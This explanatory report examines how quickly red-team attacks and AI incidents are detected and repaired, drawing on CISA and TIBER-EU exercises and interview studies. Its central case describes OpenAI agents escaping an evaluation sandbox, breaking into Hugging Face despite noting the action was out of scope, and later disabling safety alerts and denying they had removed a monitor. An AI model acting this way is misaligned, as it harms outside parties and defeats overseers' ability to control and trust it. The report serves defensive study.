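Anthropic had started to keep its promise by 15 October. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also named Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with several others. It now said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. That rule does not address whether evaluators may sell other services to that company or sell its products.

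OpenAI was further behind. In October it said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). This does not show that any assessor had started work by December.

OpenAI had also just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the company dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason, an evaluator who depends on interviews will learn less if employees are afraid to talk.

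Unlike bounties and contests, employee-like access could let an evaluator establish when an attack began, when someone noticed it and when a repair was ready, by reading incident records and questioning the staff on duty. The companies would then have to let the evaluator publish those dates.

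## Unannounced exercises against live networks

An organisation can measure detection times directly by having a red team attack a live system without warning the defenders, rather than working them out from incident records. Government agencies and central banks organise such exercises for ordinary computer networks. The exercises do not test machine learning models, but they measure detection time, which most model tests leave out.

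The exercise has to stay secret, because defenders who expect an attack read alerts they would normally skip. It also tests whether anyone reads an alert, knows whom to tell and has the authority to act.

### Five months in a federal network

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs SILENTSHIELD assessments, in which its red team imitates a hostile state's hackers for months without notice, then works with the defenders on what went wrong. In July 2024, CISA (2024) published an account of its 2023 assessment of a large civilian federal organisation. US law allows CISA to look for weaknesses in federal systems without the organisation's permission. It can test other organisations at their request, as it did for the critical infrastructure organisation described in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (CISA, 2024).

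The red team entered the federal network through an unpatched web server and, separately, through a phishing email. It took control of both main parts of the network, reached some of the most sensitive systems and moved into partner organisations. After meeting its first goals, it switched to a wider range of tools and imitated less skilled attackers, hoping the defenders would notice. Five months into the assessment, the defenders still did not appear to be investigating, and the red team told the security operations centre, the group responsible for spotting intruders, about the intrusion.

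The red team announced itself after roughly five months, before the centre had detected it. Detection would therefore have taken longer than that, but nobody knows how much longer.

CISA describes the red team as undetected throughout, but some people and programs in the organisation had noticed parts of the attack:

| What happened | Who or what noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Security software quarantined several of the red team's tools, including the first one sent by email | The software | Staff did not always review its alerts |
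| Servers behaved oddly | System administrators | They investigated for weeks, but the security operations centre did not know |
| A fault in a red-team tool sent 8 GB of data through the network in one afternoon | Nobody | The organisation's tools did not flag the traffic as unusual |

The software's detection was quick, at least for some tools, but the centre's took more than five months. The centre's time is the more useful measure, because an alert that nobody reads does not stop an attack. The red team saw the administrators' investigation and avoided it by reinstalling its own software elsewhere.

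The exercise also showed how long the organisation took to fix a known vulnerability. Soon after breaking in, the red team told a few trusted contacts in the organisation about the unpatched server. The organisation had already failed to apply an available patch for three months, and it took more than two further weeks to do so. About two weeks after the break-in, someone published working code for exploiting the same vulnerability. The red team's warning had given the organisation time to patch the server before attackers could use that code, but the organisation took too long, as can happen in the race model.

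The red team still had access after the organisation applied the patch, because it was already inside the network. The organisation never thoroughly investigated the affected servers, although CISA thinks the traces there should have led to a full incident response.

### Logs, alerts and unfamiliar attackers

The remaining three months were a form of purple teaming, in which the red team met weekly with the organisation's senior technical staff, administrators and defenders. The red team withheld specifics, such as the machines and file names it had used, so that the defenders had to develop their own ways of detecting the team.

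The defenders had poor records. The organisation kept logs for only 60 to 90 days, so after five months many records of the first break-in were probably gone. Hardware failures and limited network capacity had left other gaps, and some important data went into long-term storage before anyone analysed it. The defenders did not monitor the network's requests for internet addresses because they believed their parent organisation was doing so. To understand the full extent of the attack, the organisation had to combine logs from individual machines, internal traffic, outgoing traffic and user logins.

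The organisation's detection rules looked mainly for known signs of attack. When the defenders found one of the red team's programs, they wrote rules that uncovered several similar programs but missed the six other systems the red team was using to control machines. The defenders were used to catching the organisation's internal red team, and a new attacker with different methods evaded nearly all their rules. Models such as Phi-3 that were trained on one red team's attacks may have a similar problem.

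CISA recommends looking for behaviour that most intruders share, whatever tools they use. If a server that has never sent data to the internet starts doing so, that is suspicious even if its software looks familiar. To notice the change, defenders need a record of what the server normally does.

The organisation made several changes:

- Rapid response to alerts became part of the defenders' daily work. This let them identify new attempts to move between machines.
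- New processes detect and prevent unusual connections from servers to the internet.
- Technical staff corrected firewalls that someone had accidentally misconfigured or switched off.
- The organisation deleted more than 30% of its service accounts, which programs use to log in, and rebuilt some groups of servers from scratch.

The first two changes should shorten detection time. Deleting accounts and rebuilding servers leaves attackers fewer weaknesses to exploit, even when no one is monitoring the network.

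CISA reports "measurable improvements in response times" for known techniques but publishes no figures. Even with figures, a before-and-after comparison of one organisation could not isolate the effect of the exercise. In the later phase, the defenders knew about the red team and met its members every week, which would make almost anyone respond faster. Some of the repairs might have happened anyway, and there was no similar organisation without an exercise to compare against. A second unannounced attack by a different red team would better test whether the improvement lasted.

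### Secret tests of banks

European financial regulators have turned this kind of exercise into a standard procedure. The European Central Bank (ECB) oversees a framework called TIBER-EU, which authorities in each country can adopt for banks, insurers, payment systems and other firms. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a test works as follows:

1. The firm appoints a small control team to manage the test and keep it secret from the defenders.
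2. An outside intelligence company studies who might attack the firm and what they could learn about it, such as leaked passwords. The control team then chooses at least three attack scenarios. The intelligence company's scenarios have to cover interrupted services, altered data and leaked data.
3. The red team attacks the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks, trying to reach agreed targets. It reports to the control team every week.
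4. The control team tells the defenders about the test. The red team describes what it did, and the defenders report what they detected.
5. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, both teams replay it step by step. They then hold a purple teaming exercise on anything they could not test or still do not understand.
6. The firm writes a plan that gives each repair a priority, an expected completion date and someone responsible for it.

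The ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) asks defenders to list the actions they detected at each step of the attack. Both teams also produce timelines, which can be used to calculate a detection time for each step. The calculation should include only what the defenders noticed during the test, not any traces they first found in the logs after reading the red team's report.

A red team that gets stuck can ask for a "leg-up", such as access to part of the network. This saves weeks of effort but removes a stage at which the defenders might have detected the attack. For example, if a firm gives its red team a password on the first day, the exercise does not measure how quickly the firm notices stolen passwords.

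An exercise sometimes has to stop being secret before it ends. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) gives examples such as a real attack during the test, or defenders who have already called the police. As a last resort, the red team and the defenders may then continue the test openly. In one arrangement, called catch-and-release, the defenders report each suspicious sign to the red team. If it belongs to the test, the defenders unblock the account or machine so that the attack can continue. As with other purple teaming, this shows what the defenders can detect but not how quickly they can detect it.

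According to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025), EU law requires significant institutions to undergo this kind of test at least once every three years. The tests are far from continuous, and the framework describes them as "snapshots". Each test is expensive, and some firms are not ready for one. De Nederlandsche Bank and Deutsche Bundesbank, the Dutch and German central banks, advise in *When Will My Entity Learn the Most from a TIBER Test?* that a firm should have basic security measures in place before it is tested.

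British regulators run a similar scheme, CBEST, which tests financial institutions on their live systems. Its scenarios come from specialist intelligence companies. In 2025 the most common ones involved a compromised supplier, deceived staff or a malicious insider.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments. Firms with poorly tuned monitoring or alerts were less able to detect the simulated attack early. Others did not inspect network traffic properly, which let attackers hide among seemingly legitimate activity. The Bank of England gives no detection times or number of firms with each weakness, so the findings do not show how common slow detection is.

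Firms in the same round rated their own threat intelligence above target, and the Bank of England took their scores as a sign of well-established processes for detecting and analysing threats. Although the ratings and the attacks measured different things, a firm should probably not rely on its own rating to judge whether it would notice an intruder.

The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024) had also found gaps in firms' basic defences, and listed detection and response among the areas needing attention. The summaries do not follow individual firms from one test to the next, so these findings do not show that the tests are useless. The Bank advises firms to check that repairs work in practice, and warns that quick fixes often leave the underlying weakness in place.

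### Testing the defenders of a deployed model

A company could run a similar exercise on an assistant already in use. Suppose only four people know about the test. The red team opens ordinary customer accounts and, on Monday morning, starts sending hidden instructions to inboxes it controls. A filter flags one of the messages within 20 minutes, but no analyst opens the alert until Wednesday. The analyst who opens it does not know who can switch off the assistant's mail access, which stays on until Friday. Clearer responsibilities and more analysts could shorten the response by days, while a better filter would save at most 20 minutes.

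The replay would test the logs much as it would on a bank's network. Staff would try to reconstruct which messages the assistant read, which tools it used and what information it sent. They might find a gap like the one in Microsoft's Copilot audit log before a thief could use it. The exercise could also measure how long the repair takes, to check Anthropic's expectation that it can often adjust a filter in one to ten days.

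Random outputs make detection time harder to measure. A stolen password usually works until someone changes it, while a jailbreak may fail nine times and work on the tenth. Monitoring can be equally erratic if another model judges the messages. Suppose that model flags each attack independently with probability 2%. The first alarm then takes 50 attempts on average, which is 5 days at ten attempts a day and 50 days at one a day. Testers should therefore set a realistic pace in advance and report the number of attempts along with the detection time.

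They would also need several runs, since 100 attempts have about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of raising no alarm. For the replay, they should save the model's answers and record its version and settings.

Exercises against live models need extra rules to protect users. TIBER-EU already forbids red teams from deliberately interrupting essential services or changing data in an uncontrolled way. A model's answer can itself be dangerous, so a tester who gets past a weapons filter may have to stop before the model gives usable instructions. Testers should use invented personal data and avoid planting instructions where a real user's assistant might read them. The company should keep test conversations out of its training data, because it cannot easily remove them from a trained model the way a bank's red team removes its back doors after a test.

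Defenders who do not know about a test can also cause harm. The ECB lets control teams reveal a test when the defenders' response is likely to disrupt essential services. An analyst defending an AI service might respond to the red team by tightening a filter so much that it blocks thousands of harmless requests. Someone who knows about the test therefore needs the authority to stop the response as well as the attack.

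It is also less clear where an attack on a model begins. A stranger using an administrator's password is plainly an intruder, but someone who asks a chatbot about poisons may be a novelist who is allowed to use it. If a jailbreak takes 30 messages, the attack could start with the first message or with the first one that breaks a rule. Before the test, the red team and the control team have to choose which message counts as the start and decide what the defenders must notice for the attack to count as detected.

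The limits on where the red team may go need the same care. CISA's red team could follow its route into partner organisations, which were also part of the federal government. A company that tests a browser agent has no such authority over the websites the agent visits, so it would need the owners' permission or have to use copies of the sites. An agent can also attack outside systems without a hostile user, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, so an exercise should test whether defenders monitor the company's own agents as well as its customers.

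## Detection in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems when some of the agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

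OpenAI was not monitoring the models as a blue team would while they played the red team. It already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they did not run on these evaluations. A general network-security tool raised the alarm on 19 July, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face had ended. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had already seen agents reaching the internet without permission.

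### From the first sighting to the link

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. The others come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and from its later timeline, as quoted by skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Times are in UTC.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission (first on 26 May at 18:24, by the route they used later). An internal OpenAI team notices. |
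| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident at 19:50. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again at 00:06. |
| 11 July | Agents obtain confidential data from Hugging Face at 04:38 and run their first command there at 16:07. |
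| 13 July | Hugging Face contains the intrusion. The last intruder action it recovered dates from 14:14. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion and blames an autonomous agent system of unknown origin. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data is affected. |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 warns OpenAI of unusual activity on its own network. Staff begin stopping the evaluation at 17:37. |
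| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion into Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |

Reuters reported part of this before OpenAI published its full account. In the version published by The Straits Times, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, unnamed sources said OpenAI did not notice the intrusion until well after Hugging Face had contained it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were.

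Reuters put the first escape attempt at around 9 July. According to the dates OpenAI released in August, the agents had regained internet access a day earlier, so those dates do not make its response look any faster. Some of Reuters' other claims are harder to check, including one source's statement that monitoring had been disconnected in some earlier tests.

### Six ways to count detection time

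The incident has no single detection time, because there were several attacks and different people at OpenAI noticed different things.

| Start | End | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May: first internet access by this route | Late May: an internal team notices | A few days at most |
| 26 May: first internet access by this route | 19 July: the alert that led OpenAI to stop the evaluation | 53.7 days |
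| 8 July: renewed internet access | 19 July: alert | 11.5 days |
| 11 July: first confidential data from Hugging Face | 19 July: alert | 8.3 days |
| 11 July: first confidential data from Hugging Face | 20 July: OpenAI makes the link | About 9 days |
| 13 July: administrator access to an OpenAI service | 19 July: alert | 6.1 days |

The shortest detection time is correct for the team that noticed, but what that team knew did not stop the agents. In CISA's exercise, the system administrators' suspicions also had no effect. The 53.7 days include two occasions when OpenAI's responders saw part of the problem and let the evaluations continue or restart. Much of that period was therefore a delay in escalating the problem.

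For the attack on Hugging Face, nine days is a better figure for detection time than 8.3, because the alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own network and nobody connected it to Hugging Face until the next day. OpenAI's staff then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI might have taken longer to connect the two if Hugging Face had not been investigating too.

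The 11.5 days are probably the fairest measure of OpenAI's monitoring. The agents had no permission to reach the internet, so a defender did not need to know about Hugging Face to recognise that something was wrong when they escaped on 8 July. The first theft of data came 76 hours later, so OpenAI could have prevented the intrusion by noticing the escape within three days and stopping the run.

Staff began stopping the evaluation five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and took over a machine in a research cluster.

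### A quick repair of the wrong problem

On 5 July, OpenAI had a rebuilt version of the affected service running less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. It had also removed credentials that the agents had misused and blocked the route they had used to gain administrator access. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses failed.

OpenAI closed the known access route in a few hours, but the agents found another way out within about a day of the evaluations resuming. The repair had not addressed the agents' tendency to keep looking for ways out and share what they found. The restarted evaluation therefore served as an adaptive attack on the repair, and the agents could reach real companies if the repair failed.

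According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July incident did not know that agents were communicating without permission, or did not understand why it mattered. At least two groups of staff had already seen such communication: the team that noticed it in late May and the responders who investigated the alert on 27 June. The incident looked to the leaders like an outage caused by a compromised service, and they dealt with the outage and the service. If they had known that agents had been getting onto the internet for almost six weeks, they would have had good reason to doubt that closing one route was enough.

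OpenAI does not explain why on-call staff advised against stopping the run in June. One likely reason is that the evaluation was supposed to produce attacks. An alert that would be alarming on an ordinary network can look like a sign that such a test is working, unless the responder knows which machines the agents may attack. TIBER-EU's control teams know this during a bank's test, and someone in a similar role could have told OpenAI's responders that the agents had gone outside the test's limits.

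Sources told Reuters that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* reports that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default.

OpenAI accepts that it reacted too slowly. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and the accompanying blog post, published the same day, says they "should have".

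### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion much sooner. It uses language models to sort real warnings from routine security data, and a combination of these warnings revealed the attack. On Thursday 16 July, the company wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The intrusion began on a Saturday, and the last recovered action was on the Monday afternoon, so detection probably took about two days and no more than 58 hours.

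That was still slow compared with the agents, which went from running commands on one machine to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend alerts had taken longer.

The company closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing credentials. It reported the attack to law enforcement and told the public within three days of containing it. It used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct what had happened, which took hours instead of the days it would normally take.

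Hugging Face first tried commercial models for this work, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The strict filters described in earlier cases can therefore slow an investigation as well as inconvenience ordinary users. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it.

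The comparison with OpenAI is not entirely fair, because Hugging Face was defending a live service where nobody had permission to run such commands, while OpenAI's responders had to separate permitted attacks from forbidden ones. However, OpenAI could read the agents' reasoning, which Hugging Face could not. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope" and carried on. Detecting the attack from that note at the time would have been much easier than from odd network traffic.

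### Deadlines for alerts and pauses

OpenAI announced its first new rules on 18 August in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and published a longer plan eight days later. The main measures for detection and response are:

- **Alerts within 30 minutes.** Simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it writes, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system picking up worrying activity.
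- **Pauses by default.** The most serious alerts page safety, security and research staff at any hour. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity.
- **Automatic shutdown.** In August OpenAI was still building a system to end evaluations when nobody answers a page promptly. It eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without any human decision.
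- **Clearer escalation.** New rules will define which behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart.
- **Attacks by OpenAI's own agents.** The company wants its models to test the research environment continuously for weaknesses.

Together, the first two deadlines allow about an hour between the system detecting a serious problem and a pause, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July. But neither deadline limits how long an attack can continue before the system detects it, which depends on what the monitors can recognise and where they run.

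OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. This rule would have covered the July evaluation. For its newer Astra models, monitoring covers every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored, which could tempt a company under pressure to leave some work unmonitored.

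Monitoring suits this kind of evaluation because it doesn't have to change what the model does. OpenAI found that the safeguards in its products would have made attacks on infrastructure far less likely, by a factor of more than 100 in one comparison. An evaluation of a model's full hacking ability has to leave some of these safeguards off, but evaluators can still monitor the model.

The escalation rules deal most directly with what went wrong in July. On 27 June, responders already had an alert and decided that the run could continue, so a faster alert would have been of limited use. The new rule for serious alerts would have required them to pause the run unless they could show that the alert was false. They might still have classed the alert as less serious, and then the rule would not have applied.

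OpenAI had already trained an attacker to search for weaknesses in its Atlas browser agent, but its plan for continuous attack covers its own research systems. In August, existing red teams were doing the first assessments while OpenAI worked on automating them. OpenAI also plans automated probes to check whether its controls work. If it ran these probes unannounced, it could also measure how long detection takes.

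Some of the countermeasures aim to give agents less reason to attack. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings when the intended tools did not work. It is now training models to stop safely or ask for help when a task is broken. This should reduce escapes, but it does not warn defenders of those that still happen.

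OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it introduced the first of these changes.

### Faster alerts, slower stops

OpenAI has since tested its new monitoring by replaying the July activity. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system sent an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay probably overstates the system's performance, because OpenAI had used the same incident to improve how well its monitors recognise such behaviour. These times also seem to be measured from a later escape than the one on 8 July, which came 76 hours before the first theft of data.

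An incident on 20 September is better evidence because nobody planned it. An agent in training got past network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the run continued for about two and a half hours. If the alert was of the most serious kind, the run should have ended nearly two hours earlier under the 30-minute rule. OpenAI revised its procedures and paused training of its most advanced models.

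The investigation found other cases in which agents had reached outside services and the monitoring system had underrated their severity. Sometimes the system had treated an attempt as a failure because the agent did not find the information it was searching for, even though its requests had left the test environment. OpenAI then added two independent blocks, either of which should prevent the same kind of access.

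| Incident | Time until OpenAI noticed | Time from notice to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Access to an Australian health portal, 18 June | 54 days | — |
| Renewed escape, 8 July | 11.5 days | 5.6 hours |
| Escape during training, 20 September | About 15 minutes | More than 2 hours |
| Agents weaken monitoring, 3 and 6 October | Same day | No automatic stop |

OpenAI discovered the Australian case on 11 August while reviewing past activity. An agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines had opened both public and private files. The Australian authorities said it had not reached anyone's personal data. The case went undetected for 54 days, which is little evidence about the new monitoring because that monitoring did not exist in June. But OpenAI took another 30 days after the discovery to tell the Australian government.

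In October the agents interfered with the monitoring itself. On 3 October, an agent that a researcher had told not to send messages interpreted the instruction as covering safety alerts and turned them off. The monitor kept running and recording findings, but no alerts went out. Three days later, another agent left the monitor out while moving some code, then denied removing it. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that OpenAI detected each case the same day. Neither received the top severity rating, so the system did not stop the work automatically.

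OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The company does not know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tend to avoid monitoring. The difference may not matter much for detection at first, because a monitor that is off detects nothing in either case. OpenAI has strengthened an automatic reviewer to stop agents from disabling monitors, and is developing a system that ends any work without the required monitoring.

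Outsiders have continued to find things that OpenAI missed. In September, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found that OpenAI's agents had used two hijacked accounts to probe Hugging Face from 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that the activity seemed to go beyond what OpenAI had described in August, though there was no evidence that it led to a breach. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the May event and had privately notified Hugging Face about Wiedermann-Moeller's findings. OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties reported them publicly.

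By the end of October, there was good evidence that OpenAI could notice some escapes within minutes, but much weaker evidence that it could stop them in time. All the detection times after July come from OpenAI, although embedded evaluators could check them if they get access to the incident records. The figures also leave out attacks that nobody has found yet. If an incident in mid-October took as long to discover as the Australian one, OpenAI would not have known about it until December.

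## What practitioners say keeps findings from becoming fixes

In June 2026, OpenAI's responders investigated an alert about escaping agents and let the evaluation continue. In interviews, red teamers describe the same gap in more ordinary settings, where a tester reports a weakness but the repair comes late or not at all.

### Seventeen interviews in China

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people who attack generative AI systems in China or work closely with those who do. Five were red teamers at technology companies, and three were engineers who did red teaming alongside their main job. Two worked for firms that test other companies' systems, and five were university researchers. The others were a product manager and an outside expert on crisis management. Their systems included a shopping site, a psychological therapy app and weather-forecasting software.

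From these accounts, Ren and colleagues describe a typical workflow with four steps:

1. The testers suppose what might go wrong. In companies, they often get ideas from developers' hints, talks with clients or a manager's checklist.
2. They design the tests, usually among themselves or with a specialist such as a psychologist.
3. They attack the system and record the harms they find.
4. They propose ways to reduce those harms.

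The workflow ends with a proposal that someone else usually has to approve and pay for, and there may be little time left to do so. Eleven participants described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described tests that sometimes came just before release.

The same people often handled both attack and defence. One participant researched threats, ran simulated attacks, wrote up the results and suggested improvements to other departments. Another's team monitored a fashion app, attacked different parts of it and worked out where and how to fix them. Ren and colleagues attribute this overlap to scarce resources, pressure for efficiency and the need to keep adapting to new attacks. The colour-team proposal would divide the work among several teams. Combining the roles avoids a handover, but it can leave people judging their own fixes.

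### Resistance, inertia and "mediocracy"

Ren and colleagues group the obstacles into three kinds. One is organisational resistance, which occurs when a finding calls for major changes and influential people oppose or delay them. A tester at an outsourcing firm described attacking weather-forecasting software. His team got in through a back door, paused sensors linked to the AI system and generated false disaster reports. Managers at first thought the reports might make good social media promotion, but later they angrily ordered the team to stop. "They want the blue team to win," he said. The blue team, the defenders, could not repair the flaw, which lay in the system's architecture. Once the system was complete, finding the flaw sooner would not have helped much, because the obstacle was the cost of rebuilding.

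In cases of organisational inertia, a red team finds little because the organisation around it discourages a thorough search. The crisis-management expert recalled a manager who told testers to use their imagination and avoid attacks already documented online, assuming the engineers would have fixed those. This discouraged the testers from checking whether the fixes worked, even though real attackers have no reason to avoid documented attacks.

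Ren and colleagues call settling for mediocre safety "mediocracy". The organisation accepts that a harm exists but removes only the worst cases, often to satisfy a regulator. One participant worked on a social media bot that writes comments under users' posts. Four people divided a list of banned keywords among themselves and discussed only what was on it, so a cruel comment that used none of the words could pass the test. An engineer at a shopping company said her company aimed to be only the second-least compliant in the industry, so that regulators would go after someone else.

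The interviews are good evidence that these obstacles exist and of how they work, but they cannot show how common the obstacles are. The participants were 26 years old on average, only two were women, and more than half had less than a year of red teaming experience. Some were recruited through other participants' contacts, so their experiences may be more alike than those of red teamers in general. The first two interviews were pilots, which Ren and colleagues used to improve their questions.

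Most of the participants were attackers, and a manager might tell the weather story differently, perhaps saying that the team had gone beyond the agreed test. Ren and colleagues do not count how many findings each organisation repaired or how long repairs took. The keyword lists also reflect Chinese regulation, so companies elsewhere may settle for a different minimum. Pressure to meet a release date is probably more widespread.

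### From missing knowledge to missing authority

Five years earlier, many organisations had trouble even looking for weaknesses. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the 2020 study of 28 organisations, Microsoft researchers interviewed a model developer and a person responsible for security at each one, though in some organisations one person did both jobs. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as healthcare, finance and government.

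Only five organisations said they had working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a satisfactory answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. (The paper's introduction instead gives 25 out of 28.)

It was also unclear who was responsible for defending models, so developers, security staff and suppliers could each believe that the job belonged to someone else. Many security analysts assumed that popular libraries such as TensorFlow already resisted attacks on models. Some organisations that rented machine learning from a cloud company expected that company to make it robust.

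The sample left out startups and consisted mostly of organisations based in the United States or Europe. It also leaned towards fields that take security seriously, so organisations elsewhere may have been even less prepared.

Later interviews suggest that more people now do this work. Ren and colleagues' participants belonged to red teams of between four and 50 people. Several participants in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) described the release of ChatGPT in 2022 as the turning point. But both studies recruited people who already worked on red teaming, so they cannot show what share of organisations now has a red team.

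Eleven of the 15 red teamers in Ren and colleagues' study had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they found inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Responsibility also remains a problem, although in these accounts the difficulty is often getting someone to act on a weakness the red team has already found.

Evidence from inside companies is still thin. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attack prompts, 15 of whom were PhD students. Of the 16 industry practitioners they invited, only three took part. Nineteen of the 22 worked on single-message attacks, which would miss a jailbreak that develops over a conversation.

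### Testers with little power

Red teams may be too small or too junior to insist on a repair. In one government project that Ren and colleagues describe, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. On the fifth day of a test, one participant's boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win, to avoid trouble later.

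The work can also wear people down. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support to staff who examined harmful output, and some outsourced large amounts of labelling. One participant said her managers gradually moved the checking of pornographic output from men to women, partly because they thought women were less likely to quit. If experienced testers leave, the team may lose their knowledge of old weaknesses.

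An outside tester escapes some of this pressure but may depend on the developer in other ways. *FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes contractors, whom the developer hires, from independent evaluators, who have no such conflict of interest and can respond quickly to new problems. But independent researchers who probe a model run legal risks and can lose their access to it, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that assessors who need access to future models may feel pressure to avoid damaging findings.

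Outside evaluators can also lack time and access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of developers giving them too little time to reach confident conclusions. METR and Redwood Research staff spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but they could not query the model involved or directly access data from the relevant infrastructure, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

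Whoever writes the instructions for a red-teaming test can narrow it before it starts. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions differed widely. Some covered any bad behaviour, while others named a single subject and defined each harm in detail.

The researchers then tested how much the wording of the instructions matters. They took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. One language model used each version to write 100 attacks, and the researchers refined these against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named the risk very broadly or very precisely than when they were in between. Attacks also succeeded more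 often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they explicitly defined the harm.

People may respond to instructions differently from the model in this experiment, and a higher success rate does not mean that testers found a wider range of harms. Still, Feffer and colleagues have good reason to want organisations to publish the instructions they give testers along with the results, because readers otherwise cannot tell whether testers found no privacy leaks or were never asked to look for any.

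### "Security theater" and the replies to it

Feffer and Sinha warn of "security theater", meaning precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. The term "red teaming" is so broad that a company can truthfully say it red-teamed a model after a month of expert attacks or an afternoon of casual prompting. Readers therefore need to know what the testers tried and what the company fixed, but public reports often leave this out.

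Feffer and Sinha examined six public cases, including exercises on GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Testers found harmful or risky behaviour in all six, but no case led to a decision to withhold the model. Only half of the public accounts gave specific examples of the behaviour. Some also gave too little detail about the repairs for outsiders to judge whether they had worked. Feffer and Sinha fear that red teaming could become a stamp of approval.

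They also see a problem with authority. An internal team may never recommend blocking a release because its employer wants the product out, while an external team may recommend it but usually can't enforce it. Responses can also be slow. In one of their examples, researchers told OpenAI about an attack that made ChatGPT reveal its training data. OpenAI reduced the attack's chance of success only after the researchers published their paper 90 days later.

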